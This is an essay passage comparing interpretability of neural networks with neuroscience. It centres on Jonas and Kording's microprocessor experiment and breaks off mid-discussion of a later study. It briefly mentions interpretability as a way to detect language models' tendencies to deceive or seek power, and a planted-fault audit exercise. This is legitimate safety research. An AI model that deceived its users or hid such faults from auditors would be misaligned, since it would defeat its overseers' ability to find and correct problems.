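# Whether Full Internal Access to a System Yields Understanding: From the Microprocessor Experiment to Language Model Interpretability

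## The hope that seeing inside will explain a mind

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that explains a neural network's behaviour in terms of the representations and computations inside it. A neural network is a program made of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit adds up the numbers it receives from other units and passes on a result. The strengths of the connections, called weights, come from training on data, so programmers don't choose them and can't say offhand what any one of them is for. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots, have billions of weights.

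Anyone who has such a network's files can read every weight, record what every unit does on any input, and change any of it at will. Researchers call this full internal access, or white-box access, and no neuroscientist has ever had it for a human brain. It lets researchers investigate in practice an old question about minds, whether being able to read and alter every part of a system is enough to explain how it thinks. Some expect that it will be, given enough work. Others suspect that even complete records might not provide that explanation. Jonas and Kording (2017) tested this suspicion on a fully mapped computer chip in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*

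### Why a network is easier to study than a brain

Chris Olah, one of the first people to try to reverse-engineer neural networks systematically, set out the hopeful view in a short note, *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021). Olah admits to knowing little about neuroscience, but is struck by how much easier artificial networks are to study than brains, and lists the reasons.

A neuroscientist can record from only some neurons, for a limited number of stimuli, and with noise, whereas Olah can record the response of every unit in a neural network to millions of images and return later to the same units, unchanged. Neuroscientists also work for years towards a connectome, the complete map of which units in a nervous system connect to which, but even a finished connectome would not tell them how strong each connection is, or whether it excites or inhibits. A neural network's file contains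 both the connections and their strengths. Since researchers also know the rule by which each unit computes its output, Olah concludes that "in principle we have everything we need" to work out how the network functions, and that someone willing to look can read algorithms directly from the weights.

Experiments are also easy to run. Researchers can silence a unit, force it to a chosen value or rewrite a single connection. Olah cites one study in which silencing units removed trees and windows from the pictures a network generated, and another in which a game-playing program stopped responding to one kind of enemy but kept its other skills. In a third, researchers wrote a large piece of an image network from scratch and spliced it into the original. In the interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, he describes being able to write a network's weights by hand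 as a very high standard of understanding.

Researchers can also build the stimulus they need. A unit that responds to photographs of dogs may respond to the whole head, or only to an ear or the way fur parts. In a technique Olah calls feature visualisation, a program starts from random noise and adjusts the image until the unit responds strongly. Whatever appears in the image is there because it raised the response, although Olah notes that the result depends somewhat on the constraints researchers put on the image. There can also be few units to examine, because image networks reuse the same weights at every position in the picture. Early vision in InceptionV1, an image classifier, has about 1,000 distinct units, compared with roughly 150 million neurons in the first visual area of the human brain.

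Finally, every laboratory can study exactly the same network. Brains differ between animals, and neuroscientists soon lose contact with any neuron they have found. But Olah and colleagues elsewhere all know unit 4c:447 in InceptionV1 as a car detector and can build on one another's work. This research also causes no animal suffering, although Olah thinks it is worth asking whether artificial networks might at some point deserve moral consideration themselves.

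Hardly anyone disputes these advantages, but they concern only what evidence is available. The phrase "in principle" stands in for the step from having all the evidence to having an explanation. Olah calls that step tricky but gives examples of success, which show that it can be done for some parts of some networks.

### The tools and the present form of the hope

A few terms recur in this research. An activation is the number that a unit takes on for a given input, and the activations of one layer form a vector, an ordered list of numbers. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict a property from the activations, such as whether a word is a noun. A feature is a direction or pattern in the activations that researchers take to stand for one concept. A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections that researchers hypothesise carries out a particular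 behaviour. Ablation means disabling one part to see what fails. Steering means adding a feature's direction to the activations to see how the behaviour changes.

These tools support claims of different strength. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of the field, separates methods that only describe a network from methods that intervene on it. A successful probe shows that the activations contain some information, but researchers have to ablate or steer to find out whether the network uses it. Establishing what a direction represents is also a separate task from finding it. The word "feature" can obscure this difference. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) points out that researchers use the word both for a pattern inside the model and for the thing outside the model that the pattern represents, such as the Golden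 Gate Bridge.

By 2025 the hope had moved from image networks to language models. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, described the aim as an "MRI for AI", a check-up with a high probability of finding a wide range of faults in a finished model, including tendencies to deceive or to seek power. Developers would scan a model, treat it and scan it again. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027, though Amodei bet that a true MRI would take five to ten years.

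Amodei pointed to some striking results. Anthropic's researchers had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized language model, though he thought even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. When they amplified the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. They had also traced a circuit for a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, in which a "Dallas" feature sets off a "Texas" feature, and "Texas" together with "capital" leads to "Austin". In another exercise, one team planted a fault in a model and several other teams found it, some with the help of interpretability tools. It is hard to tell from that description how much the tools contributed. Amodei also asked what would follow if researchers knew every concept and circuit, and conceded that a gap remained between such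 knowledge and its practical use.

That gap remains in late 2026. Barez and colleagues observe that many studies assume mechanistic understanding will make AI systems safer, but that researchers have largely not tested this. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) is favourable to the field, but calls it a largely qualitative science that relies more on human judgement than on compact mathematical principles.

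### Three levels, and a cash register

The comparison with MRI leaves out that doctors can read a scan because they already know what a liver is for and what a healthy one does. The usual account of what one must know besides the parts comes from the vision scientist David Marr, whose book *Vision* (1982) distinguishes three levels of analysis. Marr explains them with a supermarket cash register.

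The top level concerns what problem the device solves, and why that problem. The register adds rather than multiplies because of what people expect of a bill: buying nothing should cost nothing, the order of the goods should not matter, paying for them in two piles should come to the same total, and returning an item should cancel its price. Marr observes that these expectations are the rules of addition. The middle level concerns the procedure the device uses to get its answer and the form in which it writes its numbers. A register might use ordinary decimal digits, add the units column first and carry to the next. The same sums in Roman numerals would need a different and much clumsier procedure. The bottom level concerns the physical parts that carry out the procedure. A child with a pencil may follow the same procedure as the register using none of the same parts.

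Marr held that the levels constrain one another only loosely, so full internal access to the register helps more with some levels than with others. It reveals the bottom level completely. For the middle level, it provides every intermediate state, which is excellent evidence, but the investigator still has to recognise that certain voltages are digits and that one of them is a carry. Access helps least with the top level, because the reason a register adds is a fact about shops that is not recorded anywhere in the machine. Marr compares trying to understand perception from neurons alone to trying to understand bird flight from feathers alone, since feathers make sense only once one understands aerodynamics.

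The makers of a neural network can know its training objective without knowing which smaller problems it learned to solve along the way. They choose the objective, so they seem to know the top level better than any biologist does, but an objective such as predicting the next word covers almost everything a language model does. Barez and colleagues likewise note that people specify how models learn, which leaves open what the models learn.

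Marr worked out the scheme with Tomaso Poggio, who recalled that an earlier version, from research on the fly's visual system, had the levels as cells and circuits, algorithms, and the behaviour of the organism. The later version dropped behaviour as a level, but behaviour remained the main source of evidence about minds. Behaviourists in the first half of the twentieth century wanted psychology to confine itself to observable stimuli and responses. The cognitive revolution of the 1950s and 1960s brought inner states back into psychology without looking inside the brain. Its researchers inferred memories, rules and representations from what people said, where they made mistakes and how long they took, and from theories of what a mind would need to behave that way. Marr counts Noam Chomsky's 1965 grammar as a true theory at the top level, since it specifies the structure of an English sentence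 and leaves aside how a brain would work it out. Marr and Poggio gave up their first algorithm for combining the images from the two eyes mainly because of experiments on human perception. According to Williams and colleagues, some interpretability researchers liken the turn to model internals to psychology's move from behaviourism to cognitive neuroscience. That comparison leaves out the decades in which psychologists had theories of inner states and very little access to them, the reverse of having access without a theory.

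### Four things "understanding" can mean

Whether access is enough also depends on what counts as success. In *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence*, Jessica Thompson remarks that neural networks are completely transparent in one sense, because researchers can inspect every parameter and know exactly which mathematical function the network computes. If they still feel that something is missing, they must have another goal. People use the word "understanding" for at least four different goals.

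Prediction means saying what the system will do on an input nobody has tried. Full access makes this trivial, since a copy of the network predicts its behavior perfectly without explaining it. Thompson repeats an old remark that the best material model of a cat is another cat. Chirimuuta argues in *Prediction versus Understanding in Computationally Enhanced Neuroscience* that a neuroscience model's predictive accuracy trades off against the understanding it gives. The Transmitter's *Trading places* describes neuroscience and machine learning exchanging roles, with neuroscientists now ranking models by how well they predict neural recordings while machine learning researchers try to explain systems they trained to predict. A prediction made without running the copy is more valuable. For instance, it would be very useful to know that a model will deceive its users in some circumstance nobody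 has thought to test.

Engineers tend to ask whether one can repair a system or replace one of its parts. For the brain, Jonas and Kording say that one understands a region when one can specify its inputs, its outputs and the transformation between them accurately enough for a synthetic component to replace it. The hand-written piece of the image network in Olah's note is an example of such a replacement.

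Control means making the system behave as one wishes, which is possible without much insight. The Golden Gate Bridge experiment changed a model's conversation fairly reliably, but nobody had to know how the model constructs a sentence about a bridge. According to Barez and colleagues, evidence that an intervention changes a behaviour is much weaker than evidence that someone has identified the mechanism. Researchers may also identify a mechanism, confirm by experiment that it matters, and still fail to control the behaviour.

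The remaining goal is an account of the procedure short enough for a person to hold in mind and reason with. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, treat this compactness as central to understanding. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but three rules are enough to play it without losing. Nobody knows a comparably short set of rules for playing Go well, despite a long history of instructional books. Lillicrap and Kording suspect that a network that recognises everyday objects is like Go in this respect, because the world it learned from is full of details that do not compress, such as the facts that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that children and clowns hold them. On this view, the code that trains a neural network is intelligible and only a few pages long, but the trained network may have no short description.

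Thompson is less strict about compactness. What scientists find intelligible changes with their training and tools, so a theory that one generation can't understand may be usable by the next, and the true explanation of some phenomenon may be complicated. Williams and colleagues would add that no single description has to serve every purpose, since the best way to divide a network into parts may differ between detecting deception and explaining how the network generalises. Both points loosen the requirement, but an account of how a system thinks still has to be something a person can use, which a list of billions of weights is not. Prediction, repair and control are valuable here chiefly as ways of checking such an account.

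### The biologist and the radio

The test of repair comes from *Can a biologist fix a radio?* (2002), an essay by the cell biologist Yuri Lazebnik that grew out of research on apoptosis, the process by which cells destroy themselves. Lazebnik was troubled that biologists could collect ever more facts about such a process and seem to understand it less. He imagines them trying to fix a broken transistor radio with their usual methods. They would obtain a large supply of identical working radios, open them, and sort the components by shape and colour. They would remove components one at a time, or shoot the radios at close range with metal particles, and note which damage went with which fault. They would end up with a catalogue of parts, some marked as essential because the radio goes silent without them.

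Biologists who had catalogued a radio's essential parts would probably still not be able to fix it. A radio can fail because an adjustable component is out of tune, even when every part is present and undamaged, and the catalogue would not show this. Engineers can find the fault with far less data because they have a standard language for circuits, in which a diagram shows what each component does, in what quantity, and how it acts on the others. Lazebnik wanted biologists to develop a similarly formal and quantitative language, and doubted that more of the usual experiments would make up for the lack of one.

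The comparison is a little unfair to biologists, because engineers drew a diagram of the radio before it was built, and nobody drew one for a cell. Nobody drew one for a language model either; Amodei quotes Olah's saying that such systems are grown more than they are built. So the essay makes a good case that a list of parts and their failures falls short of understanding, but it cannot show that better methods would fail to recover the missing diagram. Lazebnik also did not carry out the experiment, which requires a machine more complicated than a radio whose workings are already known, so that researchers can check what the methods find. Jonas and Kording, inspired by Lazebnik's essay, chose the microprocessor of an early video-game console.

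## The microprocessor experiment, method by method

In *The Neurophysiology of Classical Computation*, Jonas describes a circular problem in brain research. Researchers can't tell whether a method of analysis works without data from a system they already understand, but they can't tell whether the data are worth collecting until they have a method that works. A manufactured chip can avoid this problem because it has a ground truth, a correct account of how it works that is known independently. Jonas and Kording chose the MOS 6502, a microprocessor that MOS Technology launched in 1975. It was used in the Apple II and, in a version with fewer pins, the Atari 2600 games console.

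### How the chip computes

A microprocessor runs a program, which is a list of simple instructions stored as numbers. The 6502 has 56 kinds of instruction. One adds two numbers, one copies a number from one place to another, and one jumps to a different point in the list if some condition holds. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out and goes on to the next. It runs Donkey Kong by repeating these steps a great many times.

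Suppose the next instruction adds 30 to a running total of 20. The chip holds the instruction's address in a store called the program counter. It puts this address on its address wires, and memory returns the instruction as one byte, which is eight binary digits, or bits. The decoder, which fills about the top fifth of the chip, turns this byte into signals on control wires that open and close paths between the other parts. For an addition, the signals connect the accumulator, which holds the running total, to the arithmetic logic unit, and then let the answer, 50, back into the accumulator. The accumulator is one of several registers, which store one byte each. Programs use the registers X and Y mostly for counting and for stepping through lists in memory, and S to track a part of memory called the stack. A few single bits, the status flags, record facts about the latest result, such as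 whether it was zero.

The arithmetic logic unit adds much as people do on paper, one column at a time. Each column has a one-bit adder whose three inputs are a bit from each number and any carry from the column to its right. The sum output is 1 if an odd number of the inputs are 1, and the carry output is 1 if at least two of them are. Eight of these adders side by side can add two bytes.

A one-bit adder consists of logic gates. A NAND gate outputs 0 only when both its inputs are 1, and a NOR gate outputs 1 only when both its inputs are 0. *The 6502 microprocessor chip* (2013) explains how the designers made these gates from transistors, which act as switches that close when their input is 1. For a NAND gate, they put two switches in a row between the output wire and ground. If both close, they connect the output to ground and it becomes 0. Otherwise, another transistor, called a pull-up,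 holds the output at 1. For a NOR gate, the designers put the two switches side by side, so either one can connect the output to ground.

One small circuit connects all these levels. Programs often treat a byte as a signed number between −128 and 127, in which a top bit of 1 means that the number is negative. Adding 80 and 80 then goes wrong, because the eight bits that come out, 10100000, stand for −96. The chip marks such errors with a status flag called overflow, which a program can test. If A and B are the top bits of the two numbers and C is the carry into the top column, the rule is:

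overflow = ((A NOR B) AND C) OR ((A NAND B) NOR C)

The part before the OR equals 1 when two positive numbers produce a negative one, and the part after it equals 1 when two negative numbers produce a positive one. The chip needs only three extra gates for this because the arithmetic unit already computes A NAND B and A NOR B for other purposes.

So a transistor grounds a wire, the wire belongs to a gate, the gate helps detect an impossible sum, and the flag lets a program avoid acting on that sum. An engineer who understands the 6502 can trace such chains across the whole chip, in either direction, and ignore the lower levels when they don't matter. Electrical engineering students routinely learn to do this. Jonas and Kording hoped that the methods of neuroscience would at least lead towards a similar account.

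### From photographs to a working copy

The designers of the 6502 laid it out by hand on drafting boards, and no digital version was available. James, Silverman and Silverman (2010) rebuilt the design from photographs, as they describe in *Visualizing a Classic CPU in Action*. They photographed the surface of a chip through a microscope, stripped the chip down to its base layer, photographed it again and traced the shapes in every layer. They then used simple rules about which shapes overlap to derive the netlist, the complete list of components and connections. A netlist is comparable to a connectome, the map of connections in a nervous system. They made only 8 errors in tracing more than 20,000 components, and they caught all 8 along the way.

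The netlist contains 3,510 transistors that act as switches. The photographs did not capture the layer that marks the pull-ups, so the team inferred another 1,018 transistors from the surrounding circuits. The copy appears to be faithful. James (2014) reports in *Sim2600* that the reconstructed design ran very well when it was adapted to a reprogrammable chip and plugged into the original sockets of an Atari console and Commodore computers. Errors in the netlist therefore probably do not explain what the later analyses missed.

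Jonas and Kording ran this netlist in a fast simulator that gave them the voltage on every wire and the state of every transistor at every moment, about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second. They could also alter any transistor. The simulated chip had no noise and did the same thing each time they started it.

Jonas and Kording used three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, in place of an animal's behaviours. Nobody played the games, because the simulator had no joystick and ran only about 1,000 clock cycles per second, compared with a million or more on the real chip. They left out a fourth game, Asteroids, because it produced no picture. According to James, it waits for somebody to press the console's reset switch. Even a game that does start must first clear part of the memory and send the television a few synchronising signals, and the first visible pixels often appear only after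 the processor has run for 10,000 half-cycles of its clock. Jonas and Kording simulated ten seconds of each game, enough for more than 250 frames, but acknowledge that they "just simulated booting". This is a behaviour only in a loose sense, which limits nearly every result that follows.

### Sorting transistors by their wiring

Anatomists have long sorted neurons into types and expected each type to have its own role. Since wiring diagrams are becoming too large to sort by hand, Jonas and Kording (2015), in *Automatic discovery of cell types and microcircuitry from neural connectomics*, had already developed a statistical method that does it automatically. They assume that every unit belongs to a hidden type, and that the probability of a connection between two units depends only on their types and on the distance *d* between them. In one version the probability falls with distance along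 an S-shaped curve:

p = p_min + (p_max − p_min) / (1 + exp((d − μ) / λ))

Each pair of types has its own μ, the distance at which the probability falls halfway, and its own λ, which sets how gradually it falls. The computer then searches for the number of types, and the assignment of units to them, that best explain the wiring. The method came close to the broad classes that anatomists recognise when it was applied to 950 cells from a mouse retina, with some added information about the depth of the cells and their connections.

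Jonas and Kording applied the method only to the region of the chip that contains the registers X, Y and S. It sorted the transistors into sensible groups. One group contained transistors that store bits in time with the clock. Two others contained mostly inverters, which turn a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1. Another controlled when the registers put a value on a shared set of data wires or took one from it. In 2015 they reported this as a success, since computer architects would recognise the types. In 2017 they reprinted the result and called it superficially impressive, but nowhere near an understanding of how the processor works.

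Their opinion changed because they were asking more of the method. The groups are real, and finding them from wiring alone is an achievement. But the chip has only one physical kind of switching transistor, so a "type" here is a typical position in a circuit. The researchers needed the original schematics to say what each group did, and knowing that a transistor belongs to an inverter doesn't explain what the inverter is for.

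The wiring diagram was still useful, because the simulation could not have been built without it. But for both chips and brains, researchers had no method for inferring function from anatomy that went much beyond sorting units into types.

### Breaking one transistor at a time

A lesion is damage to one part of a system, and researchers study lesions to find out which behaviours need that part. Jonas and Kording lesioned the chip's transistors one by one, forcing each transistor's input high so that it stayed on permanently. They then started each game and checked whether the system drew its first frame. If no frame appeared, they counted the behaviour as lost.

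Lesions to 1,565 transistors made no difference to any game, and lesions to 1,560 stopped all three. Another 200 transistors were necessary for two games, and 186 for just one. (These counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors, but the discrepancy is too small to matter.) The 186 look like specialised parts, and the researchers jokingly suggest that there might be a Donkey Kong transistor or a Space Invaders transistor.

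They call the finding grossly misleading because the transistors carry out simple functions, such as parts of an addition, that are not specific to any game. The same grouping would also be unlikely to hold for other games.

The counts also depend on how the experiment defined damage and failure. A transistor that matters only after a game's first frame goes into the harmless group. The study describes its lesions as removing or eliminating transistors, but each lesion left a switch stuck on, which can have a different effect. A NAND gate with one switch stuck on still responds to its other input, while a NOR gate's output is permanently grounded. If the researchers had left the switches permanently off, the NOR gate would have kept responding to its other input and the NAND gate's output would have stuck at 1. Some transistors would then have moved from one group to another with no change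 in their function.

### A constructed example of a "Donkey Kong transistor"

The overflow circuit illustrates how a part that every program uses can seem specific to one game. The example is invented, including its start-up routines.

The circuit signals an overflow by grounding its output wire. One of its transistors grounds the wire when two negative numbers have produced a positive result. If a researcher forces this transistor on, the wire stays grounded and the chip records an overflow after every addition, including the correct ones.

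Suppose that Donkey Kong, while starting up, adds 20 and 30 and then uses the instruction "branch if overflow clear". On an undamaged chip, the sum is 50, the flag is 0, and the program jumps to the routine that draws the screen. On the damaged chip, the flag is 1, so the program doesn't jump. It continues into an endless loop and draws nothing. Space Invaders also adds numbers while starting up but never tests the flag, so a wrong flag doesn't affect it. Pitfall tests the flag too, but only once the player's character begins to move.

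| Invented start-up routine | Adds numbers? | Tests the overflow flag before the first frame? | Draws the first frame on the damaged chip? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donkey Kong | Yes | Yes | No |
| Space Invaders | Yes | No | Yes |
| Pitfall | Yes | No, only later | Yes |

The researcher would list this transistor as necessary for Donkey Kong alone. The experiment contains no mistake, and Donkey Kong can't start unless the transistor works. But the circuit does the same job for any program that tests the flag. It appears specific to Donkey Kong because no other program tested the flag before the researcher stopped watching.

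Small changes to the procedure would also change the answer. If the researcher had let Pitfall run until the character moved, Pitfall would have failed too, and the transistor would have counted as necessary for two games. If the researcher had forced the transistor off instead of on, the flag would still have been correct for 20 plus 30, so Donkey Kong would have started normally and the transistor would have counted as harmless.

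To learn what the transistor does, the researcher would have to choose the program as well as the damage. If the program did nothing but additions and checked the flag each time, the researcher would soon see that the flag was wrong whenever the sum fitted in a byte and right otherwise. Jonas and Kording recommend something similar, writing that they could have learned more from the lesions if they had made the processor repeat the same arithmetic operation at every step. They add that neuroscientists can rarely do the equivalent, because it is hard to find a behaviour that uses only one aspect of the brain.

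Lesioning parts one at a time can mislead even when the behaviour is well chosen, because parts work in combination. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, followed up on the chip result by lesioning a small network that played Space Invaders. The most harmful lesion to a single connection cut one unit's link to itself, yet silencing that unit and all its links did almost no harm. In Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, Jonas described an "incredibly vast" gap between knowing that a broken transistor stops a game and knowing how that transistor helps to compute.

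### Brightness, coincidences and rhythms

Much of what neuroscientists know about single neurons comes from tuning curves, which plot a unit's activity against some property of the input or output. A cell in the visual system, for example, may respond most to edges at a certain angle. For the chip, Jonas and Kording treated each time a transistor turned on as a spike, the brief electrical pulse of a neuron. They added up each transistor's activity over the previous 100 time steps and plotted it against the brightness of the pixel the console had just displayed. They used Space Invaders because it gave the most even spread of brightness levels, though each game has only a few colours.

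A few transistors were strongly tuned to pixel brightness. Some had a single preferred brightness and others had more complicated tuning curves, and the researchers sorted them by eye. They knew from the circuit that none of the five transistors they chose to display was directly related to pixel brightness. A separate chip generates the Atari's picture, on instructions from the processor. Without knowing the circuit, a neuroscientist might well have reported finding brightness detectors.

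They guess that the curves reflect different stages of the game. If the screen is mostly dark while a program sets up its memory, any transistor handling memory at that time will seem tuned to darkness. Brightness and activity both depend on the program's stage, and the curve shows only that they are correlated. Even a unit that does take part in a calculation may come before or after the step that matters, and its tuning curve would not show which.

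They next studied transistors as a group, picking 64 at random from those with close to average activity and recording them during the first 100 milliseconds of Space Invaders. Neuroscientists call the pattern of ones and zeros showing which of the 64 spike at a given moment a spike word. The transistors did not appear to act independently, even though almost every pair had little or no correlation. When the researchers shuffled the labels on the transistors, the number of spikes per word changed a lot, and it should have stayed the same if the transistors were independent.

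Weak correlations between pairs can add up in this way because there are so many pairs. If each of *n* units varies by the same amount and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of the total count is 1 + (*n* − 1)ρ times what it would be if the units were independent. For 64 units and a correlation of 0.05, which is hard to notice in a single pair, the variance is about four times as large. Neuroscientists have found the same combination in real neurons and often take it as a clue to how the neurons interact. The chip's statistics look remarkably similar, even though its interactions are simple ones between switches. A shared influence such as the clock could probably produce much of the effect by itself. So the test correctly detects that the transistors are coordinated, but it can't show what coordinates them or what purpose the coordination serves.

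Neuroscientists also record at a coarser scale. An electrode can pick up the combined activity of many cells around it, called the local field potential, and brain scanners measure averages over larger areas. Jonas and Kording imitated these measurements by adding up the transistor switching in several regions of the chip during Donkey Kong, giving more weight to transistors near the centre of each region and smoothing the result over time. The weighting had a standard deviation of half a millimetre on a chip only about four millimetres across, so each average covered a good part of the surrounding area.

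These averages looked quite like brain signals. Different regions had different rhythms, and the strength of the rhythms fell with frequency roughly as a power law. Neuroscientists often interpret a power law as a sign of self-organised criticality, in which a system settles by itself at the border between order and disorder. They interpret regional rhythms as clues to local computation or to communication between regions.

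The 6502 is very unlikely to be in a critical state. Its rhythms do come from real regularities, since a program that repeats a loop makes the same transistors switch at regular intervals. But the researchers regard the particular frequencies and their locations as by-products of the computation that are of little use for understanding how information flows. They had expected much sharper peaks at a few frequencies and were surprised to find such a rich spectrum in a machine with only one kind of element. Their result makes it harder to infer much about a brain's mechanisms from its rhythms alone, since a system without neurotransmitters or varied cell types can produce a similar spectrum.

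### Which region drives which

Granger causality is a statistical test that researchers use to work out which brain regions influence which others. They first predict the future of signal Y from Y's own past, and then predict it again from the past of both X and Y. If adding X improves the prediction, X is said to Granger-cause Y. A standard measure of the strength of the effect is:

G = ln (variance of the error without X / variance of the error with X)

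This is zero when X adds nothing to the prediction. In the conditional version of the test, both predictions also include the past of the other recorded regions, so that a third region's effect isn't attributed to X.

Jonas and Kording applied the conditional test to the averaged signals from five regions: two parts of the decoder, the status flags, some of the registers and part of the accumulator. For each game they cut the recording into 100 one-millisecond trials and based each prediction on the previous 20 steps. According to the test, the decoder influences the status flags and the registers, and the registers influence the accumulator. In Donkey Kong the two parts of the decoder also appeared to communicate. In Pitfall the accumulator appeared not to influence the registers.

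Some of these arrows are correct. The decoder affects the status flags, and the registers affect the accumulator. But the link between the two parts of the decoder is false, because they work independently, and the analysis of Pitfall misses the accumulator's effect on the registers. The researchers don't trace these errors to their sources. A likely explanation for the false link is that both parts of the decoder respond to the same instruction, so activity in one helps to predict activity in the other without affecting it. The missing link could mean that Pitfall's start-up rarely copies anything from the accumulator to the registers, or that such copying barely changes the regional average.

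This analysis did better than the tuning curves because some of its claims correctly described how the chip is organised. But the researchers could only pick out the correct arrows because they already knew that organisation. Even a correct arrow from the decoder to the status flags doesn't show what passes between them, and a diagram of five regions doesn't show the gates in which the computation happens.

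### Six components and 25 known signals

By 2017 neuroscientists could record from large parts of the brain in some small animals during behavior. Jonas and Kording made the equivalent recording of all 3,510 transistors. Some transistors were more active than others, and the overall activity had a periodic pattern that differed between games. But a map with thousands of rows is hard to interpret, so they used dimensionality reduction, which approximates many signals as combinations of a few.

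They used non-negative matrix factorisation. The recording is a table X with a row for each transistor and a column for each of 100,000 time steps, and the method looks for two much smaller tables whose product comes as close to it as possible:

X ≈ WH, where the entries of W and H are never negative

Each row of H describes how strongly one component is active over time, and the corresponding column of W lists how much each transistor takes part in it. With six components, W and H together have about 621,000 entries, compared with 351 million in the original table. Because no entry in W or H is negative, components can only add to one another, which tends to make them easier to interpret as parts of a whole.

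The researchers then compared the components with 25 internal signals whose purpose they knew. One component closely followed the processor's clock and another followed the clock's opposite phase, consistent with the 6502's two-phase clock. A third followed the read-write signal, which indicates whether the processor is reading from memory or writing to it. These matches are the study's clearest success, and both signals matter to how the chip runs.

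Even so, the success depended on prior knowledge. The researchers set the number of components to six by hand because six gave the most interpretable results. Comparing six components with 25 signals gives 150 correlations, and they displayed the matches that were particularly easy to interpret. The clock component is almost certainly real, but a researcher with an unknown chip would have had no list of signals to compare it with. They would have seen six curves, one or two with a steady beat, and had to guess what the beat was for. Brain researchers often take a match between a component and some variable as evidence that the variable matters to the brain. On the chip, the match shows only that the variable is strongly reflected in the activity.

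In a preprint from May 2016, Jonas and Kording remarked that cruder recordings would probably also have revealed the clock and read-write signals, because these affect the whole chip. They left this remark out of the published version, but it is a good one. If it is right, a much smaller data set could have led to the same finding as the largest one in the study.

The researchers also list reasons why the method found so little else. The three games were only starting up and left many of the chip's functions unused, so the components could not reflect those functions. The method describes activity as weighted sums, but the relations between transistors are often not sums. For example, a one-bit adder with no incoming carry outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and no weighted sum of the inputs does this. The chip is also hierarchical, with gates inside adders inside an arithmetic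 unit, but the method returns six components on a single level.

### What Jonas and Kording concluded

Jonas and Kording describe their study as a check on the naive use of these methods. The methods gave results surprisingly like those that neuroscientists obtain from real brains, but fell well short of what the researchers would call a satisfying understanding. They conclude that even unlimited data would not be enough for that. They claim that neuroscientists studying the chip "would not understand it given the approaches they are currently taking", not that it is beyond them.

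Jonas and Kording consider better theory the best remedy. If they had known that microprocessors contain adders, they could have looked for one. They would still have needed a good grasp of binary numbers and a way to isolate a small region and control its inputs, much as physiologists keep a slice of brain tissue alive in a dish. But they would have known what to look for, and they expect that the right structure would be fairly easy to test once somebody had thought of it. They are less sure that anyone will think of it for the brain. If the brain is simple, people may eventually guess a correct model by proposing and rejecting hypotheses, but if it isn't, they may never find one this way. Nobody had to guess for the 6502, because researchers know that the chip's divisions are meaningful. As Jonas and Kording write in their 2016 preprint, "the designers told us so".

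Lesion experiments would also be far more informative if the experimenter controlled exactly which code the processor was running. Jonas and Kording want analysis methods that search explicitly for hierarchical structure, or that combine recordings from several different processors. They don't oppose large data sets. Jonas made the same point to Science News, but warned against collecting them without theories that can guide the experiments and that the results could refute.

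In the meantime, Jonas and Kording recommend testing methods on the chip. Anyone can simulate it, damage it in any way, record from it for as long as they like, and then check the findings against the known design. Jonas and Kording ask how anyone could expect a method to work on the brain if it can't deal with a simple processor. They also mention artificial neural networks as another system that people were trying to reverse-engineer. They write that researchers had made some progress with networks that classify images, but that more complex networks were still completely opaque and researchers still lacked a true understanding.

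## What the chip result does and does not show

When Jonas presented the experiment at a workshop at MIT in 2015, Science News reported, some people in the audience told him they had had the same idea ten years earlier and never got round to it, while others accused him of attacking a straw man. Some of the complaints are about how Jonas and Kording experimented on the chip, and others are about whether neuroscientists could learn much about a brain from any result about a chip.

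### Whether a better experimenter would have succeeded

Jonas and Kording concede that they largely just switched the chip on and watched it, and broke parts of it without controlling what it was doing at the time. A good physiologist would not study a nervous system this way. In their defence, Jonas and Kording argue that neuroscientists are not much better off, since even a simple laboratory behaviour involves attention, cognitive processing and several senses. The games could at best have taken input from a joystick and a few switches, which they compare to the reaching tasks that dominate much research on movement.

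That excuse works for the brain but not for the chip, because an experimenter can isolate any part of a chip. In *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, Benster sketches how to use this to reverse engineer one. The experimenter first varies the voltages on a single transistor and learns that it is a switch. The experimenter then tests small groups of transistors, which turn out to be logic gates, and then puts small circuits, such as an adder, into chosen states and observes their output. Combining these findings with a wiring diagram that shows how the modules connect might produce a description that an electrical engineer would accept.

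The plan is sensible, but getting from gates to an adder is harder than it sounds, because the experimenter has to know which transistors make up the adder and which wires carry its inputs. There are about seven billion ways to choose just three transistors from 3,510. The wiring diagram rules out most of them, but it doesn't mark where one module ends and the next begins. Benster sees the same difficulty in the brain, where biophysicists have a fairly satisfying account of the single neuron but nobody knows what the modules are or whether they form a hierarchy.

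Benster also describes what a well-chosen task can add. Vladimirov and colleagues moved a striped pattern under larval zebrafish, which swim to hold their place when the water seems to carry them along. They imaged nearly every neuron in the brain, picked out small groups with similar tuning and destroyed them with a laser. Some lesions weakened the swimming, as expected. But when they destroyed an area thought to be important for swimming, the fish swam more often. Benster thinks we would learn nothing about how a microprocessor functions from such lesions alone, and has more hope for the team's other experiments, in which they stimulated small groups of neurons and watched which others responded.

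Better analysis could help too. In *Learning domain-specific causal discovery from time series*, Wang and Kording (2022) used the same chip to test whether a method could learn to recognise cause and effect from examples. They disturbed each transistor in turn and noted which others changed within half a clock cycle. In the first 128 half-cycles, only about 300 of 36,000 transistor pairs showed such an effect. They then trained a transformer, the kind of network used in language models, on recordings of pairs from one half of the transistors, each labelled as causal or not, and tested it on pairs from the other half.

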